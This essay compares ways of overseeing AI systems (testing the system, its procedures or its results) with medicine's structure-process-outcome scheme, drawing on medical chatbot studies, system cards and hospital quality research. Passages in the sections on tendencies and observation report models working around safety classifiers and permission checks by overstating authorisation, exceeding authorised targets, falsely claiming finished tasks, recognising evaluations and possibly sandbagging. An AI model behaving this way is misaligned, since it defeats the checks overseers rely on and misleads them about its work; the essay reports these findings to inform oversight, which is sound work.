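# Should AI Oversight Judge the System, Its Procedures or Its Results?

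## The three things an overseer can judge

AI oversight means checking whether an artificial intelligence system is safe and useful enough for what people do with it. Regulators, outside auditors, academic researchers and developers' own safety teams all do some of this work. They can judge the system itself (what it can do and how it behaves in tests), the procedures a company uses to train and deploy it, or the results, meaning how its use affects people. Medicine has faced much the same choice since the 1960s, between what it calls structure, process and outcome, and hospitals have had decades to learn how each kind of evidence fails.

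An overseer deciding whether ChatGPT is safe for health questions must choose what to judge. More than 300 million people a week ask it such questions, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the July announcement of a feature that lets American users connect their medical records to the chatbot.

An inspector of the system would give it cases and grade the answers. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, did this with an earlier version of the feature. They wrote 60 short patient descriptions, varied each in 16 ways (for instance, by changing the patient's race or adding a relative who plays down the symptoms), and asked how soon the patient needed care. In 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies, the chatbot advised seeing a doctor within a day or two instead of going to an emergency department.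 This evidence is narrow, because all 64 answers came from four descriptions of two conditions, and asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, later gave the basic version of the same descriptions to six of the most capable general-purpose models of the time. On the four emergency descriptions, the failure rate was 17% with the original answer format and 50% when the models answered in free text.

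An inspector of procedures would spend less time with the chatbot and more with the company's staff and paperwork. OpenAI says that hundreds of physicians help write realistic scenarios and scoring guides, that physicians test the product before release, and that testers attack its safeguards in red-team exercises. The inspector would ask what happened when a physician found a dangerous answer, and who could have delayed the launch. The announcement reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on a test of difficult health tasks, but it doesn't give a minimum score for release.

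An overseer who judges results would look at what happens to patients. eWeek's *OpenAI Makes ChatGPT Health Available to US Adults on Web and iOS* reports a lawsuit by a pastor who alleges that ChatGPT's advice delayed treatment for a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Even if the allegation is true, one case cannot show how often such delays happen, or how often the chatbot sends someone to hospital in time. Comparing patients who have access to a chatbot with patients who don't can show this. For *Directional AI Advice* (2026), researchers at a public hospital in Sichuan randomised access to a chatbot as patients booked appointments, then linked its use to their clinical records.

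### Donabedian's triad

The medical version of this scheme comes from the physician Avedis Donabedian. His *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (2005), a reprint of a 1966 paper, reviews how researchers of the time judged doctors and hospitals. Structure is the setting and resources for care, such as equipment, staff qualifications and how an institution organises and pays for its work. Process is what practitioners do for the patient, from taking a history to operating. Outcome is the result for the patient, such as recovery, restored function or survival.

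Each kind of evidence rests on an assumption, and for structure it is that "given the proper settings and instrumentalities, good medical care will follow". Structure is attractive to inspect because diplomas and laboratories are easy to check, but its link to good care was inconsistent in the studies Donabedian reviewed. Better care was associated with physicians' training, though in a complicated way, and with laboratory equipment and an appointment system. It was not associated with owning an X-ray machine or belonging to a professional association. Hospital accreditation, which inspectors granted largely for meeting organisational standards, had no independent relation to the quality of care in New York City.

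Judging a doctor by process means assuming that doctors already know what good care is and checking whether this one applied it. Donabedian conceded that such judgments are less stable and less final than a count of recoveries. They may still be more relevant to whether a doctor practises properly.

Outcomes are appealing because hardly anyone disputes that survival and recovery matter, but Donabedian had many reservations about them. A patient's recovery depends on what medicine is able to do and on many other factors, as well as on how well the doctor did the work. Some outcomes take decades to appear, long after the appraisal is over. Often nobody knows what success rate to expect, so only a controlled comparison is informative. Survival is the wrong measure for a disease that cripples without killing. Even an apparent success can mislead. Fixing a dislocated hip in a certain position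 counted as good medicine for white patients, but it could cripple a Navajo patient who spent much of the day on the floor or in the saddle. A bad death rate also does not show where the fault lies.

Donabedian still held that outcomes "remain the ultimate validators of the effectiveness and quality of medical care". Care exists for the sake of health, so a rule about process or structure is justified by its effect on health. Until someone has shown that effect, the rule has what he called a conditional or interim validity. This is compatible with the points above, because outcomes can be the ultimate test of such rules without being the best way to judge a particular doctor this year.

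In hospital statistics, case mix is the make-up of the patients a hospital treats. For an AI system, it is the mix of users and situations the system encounters. Risk adjustment statistically corrects results for differences in case mix. One risk-adjusted measure is the standardised mortality ratio, which is the number of deaths a hospital recorded divided by the number expected for its case mix, often multiplied by 100.

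Half a century before Donabedian's paper, the Boston surgeon Ernest Codman campaigned much less cautiously for judging care by its outcomes. He wanted every hospital to follow every patient until it knew whether the treatment had worked and, if it had not, to ask why. In 1914 he resigned from the Massachusetts General Hospital and immediately applied to return as its chief surgeon, arguing that his results were better than his colleagues'. His system was subtler than his slogan, "end results", suggests. As Donabedian (1989) points out in *The End Results of Health Care*, Codman used a bad result only as a reason to review the case and classify the failure by cause: the surgeon's skill or judgment, the equipment, the patient's circumstances, or a disease no one could have cured. He made no statistical adjustment for case mix, and may not have needed one because he had a clinical verdict on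 each patient.

The triad became the standard way to organise quality measurement in health care, but people have oversimplified it. Berwick and Fox (2016) complain of readers who reduce it to a technocratic model of inputs, processes and outcomes, when Donabedian claimed to offer a way of thinking and "no solutions".

### Where the map to AI is inexact

Carried over to AI, the scheme looks roughly like this.

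| What the overseer examines | Examples in health care | Examples in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Structure (health care) or system (AI) | Staff qualifications; laboratory equipment | Score on a capability evaluation; answers to test emergencies; strength of safeguards under attack |
| Process (health care) or procedures (AI) | A full patient history; a justified operation; follow-up of abnormal findings | Physician testing before release; a safety framework; permission prompts around medical records |
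| Outcome (health care) or results (AI) | Survival; recovery; restored function | Treatment failures among patients; delayed emergency care; leaked medical records |

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do when evaluators try to draw out its best performance. A safety framework is a developer's published rules on which risks to test for and what to do when a system crosses a threshold. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can draw on every row of the table.

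The rows do not line up perfectly, because hospitals and AI developers work in different orders. A hospital has its staff and equipment before it treats anyone, so structure comes before process. An AI developer uses training procedures to produce the system, then adds deployment procedures around it, and the results follow from the combination. The middle row of the table therefore covers two stages, one before the system exists and one after. OpenAI's dedicated training on health conversations happens before there is a finished model to inspect, while its permission prompts, which ask users before ChatGPT draws on their medical records, only make sense once the model exists. Evidence about training is less direct than evidence about deployment, because more can go wrong before the system reaches the patient. Results can also lead to changes in the system. In early testing, over 70% of health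 conversations among people with access took place outside the dedicated health section, so OpenAI redesigned the product.

Donabedian's "process" also doesn't match an AI company's procedures. In medicine, process covers what a practitioner does to a patient, whereas an AI company's procedures are mostly things its staff do to a model. The nearest equivalent of Donabedian's process is what a chatbot tells a frightened parent at night, which has no row of its own because it falls somewhere between the system and its results.

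In both AI and medicine, the quality of a document can differ from the quality of the work it describes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded companies' published frameworks and gave one 25% for its account of its governance structure, because it outlined a decision process without enough detail on which bodies take part. The grade applies to the document, and the company's conduct could be better or worse. Donabedian saw the same problem in medical charts, where it may be unclear whether a reviewer is "rating the record or the care provided". The scoring in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) similarly distinguishes governance activity from risk reduction.

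The right form of oversight also depends on which part of a hospital we compare the model with. If we compare it with a piece of equipment, like a ventilator, the natural form is inspection before sale. Ramaswamy and colleagues lean this way when they suggest that consumer health AI may need the kind of premarket safety evaluation that medical devices undergo. Inspection works best on a product that behaves the same way each time and doesn't change. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* dates one model for free users to March 2026 and a much improved one to May, so a certificate issued in February would have been out of date by the summer.

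If the model is more like a practitioner, an overseer would license it by examination and then review its work. Language models already score almost perfectly on medical licensing exams. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether that knowledge helps people who consult them. They gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and assigned them at random to use one of three chatbots or whatever help they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. Often the user had left out something important. In one pair of conversations, users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words and got opposite advice. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and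 Command R+) are old by now, and the drop may well be smaller with newer ones. Relying on an exam is still open to objection, because a licence presumes that those who do well in the exam will also do well in the clinic. The studies of general practice that Donabedian reviewed gave some support for that presumption in human doctors, since those who did one part of the job well tended to do the others well, but nobody should assume it of a language model. Donabedian also noted a weakness in watching practitioners at work, which is that doctors may change their habits when they know a colleague is observing. The AI counterpart is evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model can tell a test from ordinary use.

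An overseer can also judge results by testing the model in a trial, as one would test a medical treatment. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomised 103 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without an AI assistant. They enrolled 9,691 patients and counted treatment failures over the following 14 days. Of the three approaches, a trial gives the most direct evidence, but it is slow. This one appeared eleven months after the last patient enrolled.

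None of the comparisons is quite right. A chatbot does similar work to a practitioner, but enormous numbers of people receive the same chatbot, as they would a drug. That is a reason to borrow from more than one kind of oversight, and to be suspicious when a developer or a critic argues from a single comparison.

### A chain of means and ends

Donabedian preferred to speak of "an unbroken chain of antecedent means followed by intermediate ends", in which each step is the end of the one before it and a means to the one after. Sorting evidence into three categories can obscure this by making means and ends seem separate. For a medical chatbot, the chain might run from training to a model that recognises an emergency, then to advice the user understands, a trip to hospital, and survival. He argued that the link between each pair of neighbouring steps needs its own check, and that a causal inference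 is weaker when the steps it connects are further apart.

These links sometimes fail in practice. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews one study in which 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may not have needed to, but either way, the number of correct warnings would have been a poor estimate of the number of patients treated.

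In the Kenyan trial, the process improved, but it is unclear whether the results did. Expert reviewers found that clinical officers with the AI assistant wrote better notes, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. Yet treatment failed for 2.2% of their patients, against 2.0% in the comparison group. After Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were about a quarter lower with the assistant, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. Someone who had read only the notes would have been much more confident that patients benefited.

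Many useful measures fall in the middle of such a chain. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and had another AI model rate the answers. That model rated about one conversation in five as high-risk. When it also saw what users had revealed about themselves in earlier conversations, the share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. This method comes closer to measuring results than any set of invented cases, because the people and their ailments were real. It resembles a review of a doctor's charts. But nobody followed up with the users to find out who took the bad advice, so Roy Chowdhury and Garimella treat the scores as measures of risk rather than of harm that occurred.

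A blocked attack is also both an outcome and a means. Suppose a stranger tries to trick the chatbot into revealing someone's medical records and a safeguard stops the attempt. The block is an outcome for the engineers who built the safeguard but a means to privacy for the patient, and it gives little information about attempts that nobody noticed. Similarly, a near miss, such as a dangerous dose that a pharmacist catches, is both the end of one step and a warning about the next.

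Overseers value measures like these because they are available early. A leading indicator is something measurable now that predicts a later result, and its usefulness depends on how closely the two are linked. That link can weaken once someone's reputation or licence depends on the number, because they may game it. Gaming means improving a score without improving what it is meant to measure. For example, a company that wanted to report more blocked attacks could start counting clumsy ones.

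## Testing the AI system itself

A developer deciding whether to release a model has no results from public use yet, so it relies mostly on tests. It reports these tests in a system card, a document published with the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Fable and Mythos are one model with two sets of safeguards. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos blocks fewer, and only vetted people and organisations have direct access to it.

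### From a feared harm to a decision

Evaluators start with a harm, such as a chemical or biological attack by someone who had a chatbot's help. They cannot stage an attack, so they work out which abilities a model would need to make one easier, and test for those. Anthropic uses two levels of ability. At the lower level, CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. At the higher level, CB-2, it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons.

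The next step is elicitation, or drawing out the best performance the model is capable of. Without it, a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may have lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or needed a better question. Evaluators therefore run many of these tests on versions with few or no safeguards. Anthropic uses Mythos for this, and sometimes a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards.

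Evaluators then compare the performance with the threshold. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Sometimes the comparison gives no clear answer. In a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign by itself, the helpful-only version scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had apparently become too easy for strong models and the campaign's targets were simulated.

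The last step is to decide what to do, and a company can still release a model that crosses a threshold. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra widely, although its system card rated it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity (OpenAI, 2026). A company can also give different ratings to models it launches together. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for its ability to contribute to AI development and GPT-6.2 Sol below that level, though it rated both Critical in cybersecurity. In practice, then, a capability test mostly determines how strong the safeguards must be, and someone has to test the safeguards too.

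### Capability, tendency and safeguards

Testing what a model can do is different from testing what it tends to do when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Donabedian drew a similar distinction between doctors' capacity to provide care and the care they actually provide. A researcher can pick or invent unusually stressful cases to study capacity, but needs a representative sample to study actual care. Similarly, a test of whether a model could help to make a weapon doesn't have to resemble ordinary use, but a test of whether it misleads its users should.

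Anthropic ran an automated audit of Mythos 5.1's behaviour to look for bad tendencies. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, another recent model, and better than Mythos 5, but the overall result combines improvements and declines. Mythos 5.1 cooperated with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5 and was more willing to accept claims of authorisation that it could not verify. It was less likely than previous models to ignore explicit constraints or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. A hospital might therefore prefer it to Opus 5 for unsupervised paperwork, though Opus 5 might be the better choice for a service open to anonymous strangers.

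*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of that model, reports results from a narrower test, in which OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible task and recorded whether they went beyond the target they had authority to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is strong evidence of progress on this failure, unless the training came too close to the test. But OpenAI designed the test in response to an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Evaluators are less likely to have a test ready for a failure that nobody has seen yet. Anthropic adjusted for this sort of ignorance when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

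Developers usually build safeguards in layers. They train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests and add separate programs, called classifiers, that screen its inputs and outputs. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) illustrates why evaluators should test each layer separately. OpenAI gave this outside group several versions of the model with different safeguards switched off. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused requests for help with evading biological screening, unlike earlier models. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. The versions with full safeguards had refused them throughout, so someone who tested only the finished product would not have known that it depended on a single layer.

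A safeguard can also fail by blocking too much. A chatbot that refused every question about bacteria would resist attacks very well but be useless to a hospital laboratory. It is therefore hard to judge a safeguard by how many attacks it stops without also knowing how much legitimate work it blocks. In cybersecurity, Anthropic accepts that Fable 5.1's classifiers block some harmless requests, less often than Fable 5's did at launch but more often than Opus 5's.

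### Accreditation and surgical volume

In hospitals, the closest equivalent to testing the system is a structural measure, and researchers have studied two of these extensively. One is accreditation, in which inspectors check a hospital against a list of standards. The other is surgical volume, the number of operations of a given type that a hospital performs each year.

*Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam, Figueroa and colleagues, 2018) used 4.2 million admissions of patients aged 65 and over to compare 3,337 hospitals accredited by an independent organisation with 1,063 inspected by a state agency instead. The study compared hospitals in the same region and adjusted for patients' age, sex, poverty and illnesses, and for hospital features such as size. Among patients with 15 common medical conditions, 10.2% died within 30 days at accredited hospitals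 and 10.6% at state-inspected hospitals. This difference was not statistically significant under the strict threshold that Lam and colleagues had set in advance to account for making several comparisons. After six common operations, mortality was 2.4% in both groups. The readmission rate after medical treatment was slightly lower at accredited hospitals (22.4% against 23.2%), and this difference was significant under the same threshold. Patients rated their experience slightly higher at state-inspected hospitals.

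Inspectors had visited both groups, so the study does not show that inspection is useless. It tests whether the accreditation label helps patients choose between hospitals, and the label seems to help very little. Still, a difference of 0.4 percentage points is four deaths per thousand admissions, and the data are compatible with a true difference of up to eight.

Pellegrini (2019), in a column for the American College of Surgeons, argued that research on accreditation should look at the outcomes accreditation is designed to improve, and counted 135 favourable articles out of 170. The argument is fair, but the count is weaker evidence because it ignores the size of the benefits and the quality of the studies. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a more selective systematic review, found 24 studies of patients' clinical outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit,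 five reported no benefit, and none found overall harm. Some of the favourable studies compared hospitals by how fully they complied with the standards, which a pass-or-fail certificate does not show, and found lower mortality where compliance was high. The choice of accrediting body seems to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compared hospitals accredited by two rival American bodies and found no significant difference on the vast majority of measures.

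Surgical volume is a cruder measure, yet for some operations it predicts deaths much better. *Hospital Volume and Operative Mortality in Pancreaticoduodenectomy and Hepatectomy* (Shindo, Endo and colleagues, 2026) studied 47,088 Japanese patients who had the head of the pancreas removed. At hospitals that performed 19 or fewer advanced liver, bile duct and pancreas operations a year, 3.1% of these patients died, compared with 1.1% at hospitals that performed 50 or more. Patients at the lowest-volume hospitals were somewhat older and sicker, but adjusting for this narrowed the gap only a little. *Hospital volume and surgical mortality in the United States* (Birkmeyer, Siewers and colleagues, 2002) found a wider gap in older American data, with 16% of patients dying after pancreatic surgery at the lowest-volume hospitals and 4% at the highest-volume ones.

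Two things could explain why more patients survive at hospitals that operate more often. Practice may make surgeons better, and doctors may refer more patients to hospitals that already do well. *Should operations be regionalized?*, an early study of the question, raised both explanations and found no relation between volume and survival for gallbladder removal. A patient choosing a hospital doesn't need to know which explanation is right, but a regulator who wants small hospitals to operate more often does, because the extra operations will not make those hospitals safer if referrals explain the pattern.

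The Japanese data also help show where a threshold should go. The country's society of liver and pancreas surgeons requires at least 50 advanced operations a year for its higher grade of certification and 30 for the lower. Mortality fell as volume rose and levelled off at about 50 operations a year, which supports the higher threshold. The case for 30 is weaker, since Shindo and colleagues found no clear difference between hospitals with 20 to 29 operations and those with 30 to 49. The thresholds for CB-1 and CB-2 can't be checked this way because there have been hardly any attacks. They rest on expert reasoning about what holds attackers back, so their validity is what Donabedian called interim.

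### Behaviour under observation

A test of a model's tendencies is useful only if the model behaves the same way in use. Researchers who watched doctors at work faced a similar worry, that being observed changes behaviour. They argued that the doctor often didn't know the study's purpose, soon got used to the observer and couldn't change settled habits anyway. They added that any change would make the doctor look better than usual, so at least the direction of the error was clear. Donabedian was not fully persuaded, and called measuring the effect of observation an unsolved problem.

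Unannounced inspections later let researchers measure how being inspected affects hospital care. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during an inspection week with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. Because the hospitals did not choose the week, the two groups were very similar. Thirty-day mortality was 7.03% for inspection weeks and 7.21% for the others. After adjustment, the difference was 0.12 percentage points, with a plausible range from 0.01 to 0.22. In major teaching hospitals, mortality fell from 6.41% to 5.93%, then rose again after the inspectors left. The staff could apparently give slightly better care than usual, so an inspector who took that week as typical would have slightly overestimated the quality of care. It is unclear what the staff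 did differently, because infections and the other secondary measures did not change significantly.

Evaluation awareness raises the same suspicion about AI models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a review of the system card for those models, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing when it was in an evaluation. These signs do not prove that the model behaves differently in tests, and a model may recognise a test without showing any. The reassurances that Donabedian reported are weaker here, because a doctor who is putting on a show will eventually tire of it and a model will not. A model that recognises a test could look safer than it is by behaving better when the test measures its tendencies, or by doing badly on purpose when the test measures dangerous capabilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

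One remedy is to look at behaviour outside tests. Before release, Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 in use inside the company and found no sandbagging, but it did find rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. In these cases, which made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, the model was trying to complete the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. That rate is reassuring for one user, but less so for a large service. At 0.01%, a company that produces a hundred million responses a day would produce ten thousand such responses daily. The figure also leaves out any cases the monitors missed.

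### Capability added after release

Even if the model behaved naturally and the evaluators drew out everything it could do with the tools they had, other people will have different tools. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that a growing share of progress comes from what they call non-model gains, improvements that do not depend on advances in the underlying model.

The simplest way to improve a model's results is to give it more computing time. Many models do better when they can spend longer on a problem or make several attempts, and a weak model can match a stronger one this way. In one example from Goemans and colleagues, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 outperformed Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on a series of benchmarks by producing 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Both models are old by now, but the point holds for newer ones. The effect of extra computing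 time complicates any policy that concentrates on the strongest closed models or on those that took the most computing power to train, because someone who can't get past a closed model's safeguards may be able to run a weaker, freely downloadable one for longer.

Tools can also make a model more capable. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with software for reading and debugging code, and became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown security flaw. Developers try to anticipate combinations like this when they test, but they can't try them all, and once people know that one works, others can freely copy it. Goemans and colleagues concede that most of the software people build around models adds nothing dangerous.

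The hardest gains to test come from restricted assets, such as classified data or specialised military hardware. A government might connect a model to a store of undisclosed software flaws that the developer has never seen. Few organisations hold such assets, so this concern is narrower, but the effect could be large. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance by the same amount as training with a thousand times more computation would have.

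For these reasons, they think evaluators should stop looking for the absolute limit of what a model can do and ask what someone with given resources could get out of it in a given time. That seems right, and it makes test results easier to interpret, because each result is tied to specific resources and a specific time. It also shows how little of both evaluators can have. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra 18 days after it first got access, while people who want to misuse the model can keep trying for as long as it is available.

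The underlying model arguably still matters most, since better tools do little for a model that is too weak to use them. Goemans and colleagues accept that testing the model will remain necessary, but they claim it becomes less sufficient over time, especially if future models go on learning after release or control robots. A model that fell short of a capability threshold in September may therefore cross it in March without anyone having retrained it, so evaluators need to date their verdict and repeat the test.

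### What users do with it

Even a perfect account of the system would leave out the people who use it. In the British trial by Bean and colleagues, the chatbots almost always named a relevant condition when they read the full case, but they mentioned one in only 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, depending on the model. The participants then named one in at most about a third of their final answers. So the larger loss came between the chatbot's correct suggestion and the participant's own conclusion.

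The chatbots suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only about a third of the suggestions were correct. Users had to choose among them without medical training, which helps explain how they lost the right answer. The comparison group, who mostly used search engines or health websites, had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The two groups judged how urgently to seek care about equally well. The models were mediocre at this even by themselves, with 56.3% correct.

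Bean and colleagues also checked whether a test without human users would have revealed the problem. They scored the models on exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while real users working with it succeeded less than 20% of the time. They then had another AI model play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, and they struggled with different scenarios than people did. The models were old and the participants were imagining their symptoms, so the numbers should not carry over to a sick person using a current chatbot. But a developer could use the same method before release to test a system together with its users.

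In education, too, three randomised trials of AI tutors from 2026 had different results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, 2026) reports that mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations after teachers led eight weeks of lessons with a tutor based on Google's Gemini. That is more than a year of typical progress there, and would move an average student ahead of about 60% of the class. The stronger students gained most. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) covers 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy, an online learning service, with an AI tutor added. Students seldom opened the tutor, and the gains were small and similar to those from Khan Academy without it. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares sections of the same course across 30 instructors at a US university. It reports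 that access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations, which would put an average student behind about 64% of the class.

The tutors, the students' ages and the measures of success all differed, so nobody can attribute the contrast to how people used the tutors. The tutor in Sierra Leone may have been better. But an evaluator who graded only the tutors' explanations could not have discovered that the students in Tennessee hardly used theirs, or that a teacher led the sessions in Sierra Leone.

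### Where system tests are strongest

These gaps matter less when overseers can't safely wait to see the harm. If a chatbot gives poor advice about a sore throat, an overseer can count the errors and correct the product. An overseer who relied on results to judge the risk of a biological attack would have to wait until one had happened. A test that is only roughly informative is then worth acting on, because a false alarm would block some research, while a miss could kill a great many people. Anthropic's uncertainty about CB-2 was a reason to keep its biological safeguards in place, and SecureBio's discovery led to a repair at least four days before the public had the model.

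System tests are also strong where proof can replace sampling. An ordinary test tries some inputs, and the tester has to hope that the rest behave similarly, whereas a proof covers all the inputs within its scope. Proofs about software used to take a great deal of work, and verifying one operating system kernel, seL4, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check every step of these proofs. In some cases Claude found bugs and had to fix them first. One proof shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

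The proof covers only one kind of error, in programs that do one thing at a time, and it doesn't guarantee anything about larger inputs. The libraries are also ordinary software, with rules that a programmer wrote, rather than language models. For a medical chatbot, this kind of proof suits the code around the model. It might establish that the program controlling access to a patient's records never releases them without permission. It can't establish that the chatbot gives good advice, because no one has managed to define good advice in a form that a computer could check.

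## What hospitals learned from measuring procedures

Good medical care, like good advice from a chatbot, is hard to define in full. Hospitals instead define specific steps, such as giving aspirin after a heart attack, and count how often their staff take them. Researchers call these counts process measures. Hospitals have collected them for decades, so researchers can check whether hospitals that follow the right steps more often also get better results.

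### From a trial to a percentage

Designing a measure starts with evidence that a step helps, preferably from trials that randomly gave it to some patients and withheld it from others. When no such evidence exists, expert consensus has to suffice, according to *Performance Measures for Alcohol and Other Drug Services*. The measure's designers then decide which patients should receive the step. The number of these patients is the denominator of a rate, and the number of them who received the step is the numerator.

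Suppose a hospital admits 240 people with heart attacks in a year. The measure excludes 40 of them: 15 who are allergic to aspirin or already bleeding, and 25 who leave for another hospital within hours. Of the remaining 200, 190 get aspirin on arrival, so the hospital scores 95%. Without the exclusions, it would score 79% (assuming that none of the other 40 got aspirin there) and would look careless for rightly withholding the drug from bleeding patients.

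Rubin, Pronovost and Diette (2001), in *The advantages and disadvantages of process-based measures of health care quality*, warn that it is hard to specify which patients are eligible for a treatment, because there can be many exceptions, and that someone has to revise the definition as treatment advances. Once eligibility is defined, a process measure generally needs little further correction for case mix. A hospital with frail patients should expect more deaths than one with healthier patients, but it should still give aspirin to everyone who is eligible.

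Measures also depend on what staff write down. American asthma guidelines cover drugs, regular check-ups, teaching patients to look after themselves and avoiding triggers, but the data may show only whether a pharmacy dispensed the drug. Written records can also make a hospital's care look better than it is. One American measure tracked whether, before discharge, smokers had received advice to quit, and a hospital could meet it by printing the same sentence on every discharge summary. The measure's sponsors later dropped it.

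### Reasons to watch the work

Lilford, Brown and Nicholl (2007), in *Use of process measures to monitor the quality of clinical practice*, recommend process measures above all when an outside body will use the results to reward or punish. One reason is that a process score, unlike a death rate, shows a department what to fix. A department that learns it is slow to operate on broken hips can work on reducing the delay, which is largely within its control, whereas one that learns only that its death rate is high may put its effort into disputing the figure.

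Measuring procedures can also make comparisons between hospitals fairer. Lilford and colleagues suggest counting errors per opportunity instead of per patient. A very sick patient might need twenty steps and a healthier one only four, so a hospital with sicker patients will make more mistakes per patient even if its staff are just as careful. Dividing by the number of steps removes part of this bias, but some remains because sicker patients also put staff under more strain. Deaths can't be adjusted in the same way because each patient can die only once, regardless of how many steps their care involves.

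Process measures also help when harm takes a long time to appear. If a mother with rhesus-negative blood has a rhesus-positive baby and the staff forget to give her an injection of anti-D antibodies, the danger is mainly to a later baby. But anyone who checked her notes could find the omission within days.

Lilford and colleagues also argue that process measures can help improve average hospitals as well as identify the worst. In 20 randomly chosen British maternity units, they found no correlation between how well a unit followed one evidence-based standard and how well it followed another, so even a unit with good overall results probably had something to fix. They calculate that, if quality follows a bell curve, making every hospital 10% better would produce a 10% gain in health, compared with 7.2% from improving only the worst tenth.

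That calculation leaves out the cost of the improvement, so it is less favourable to process measures than it looks. Getting 72% of the benefit from a tenth of the hospitals might well be better value for money. But a regulator would first have to find the worst tenth, and death rates are a poor way to do that. According to modelling that Lilford and colleagues cite, more than half of the institutions with the worst care have death rates in the normal range.

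Mant (2001), in *Process versus outcome indicators in the assessment of quality of health care*, adds that process measures are more sensitive than outcome measures to differences in care. Mant and Hicks (1995), in *Detecting differences in quality of care*, had compared the sensitivity of the two for heart attacks. But Mant concedes that outcomes can reflect aspects of care that are hard to measure directly, such as an operator's skill. A surgeon can complete every step on a checklist and still operate clumsily. Mant would therefore invest in outcome measures where differences in care are likely to cause large differences in outcome, and where the outcome is common enough for a real difference to show up.

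### What the scores predicted

Bradley and colleagues (2006), in *Hospital quality for acute myocardial infarction*, tested whether hospitals that more reliably performed the measured steps in heart attack care had lower death rates. They used data from 962 American hospitals for 2002 and 2003. The measures covered aspirin and two other kinds of drug, advice on smoking, and how long patients waited for treatment to restore blood flow to the heart. Together they explained only 6.0% of the variation between hospitals in risk-adjusted mortality within 30 days.

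Werner and Bradlow (2006) studied more hospitals and more conditions in *Relationship between Medicare's hospital compare performance measures and mortality rates*. Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, had begun to publish process scores on a website called Hospital Compare. They compared ten of these measures, for heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia, with risk-adjusted death rates at 3,657 hospitals in 2004. They contrasted hospitals ranked at the 25th percentile with those at the 75th.

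Heart attack mortality at the higher-scoring hospitals was 0.6 percentage points lower after 30 days and 1.2 points lower after a year. The differences were between 0.1 and 0.5 points for pneumonia, depending on when the deaths occurred, and at most 0.2 points for heart failure. Six fewer deaths per thousand heart attack patients after 30 days is a worthwhile improvement, but only a weak reason for a patient to travel to a distant hospital. Only about half of Medicare's beneficiaries lived within 30 miles of a high-scoring one.

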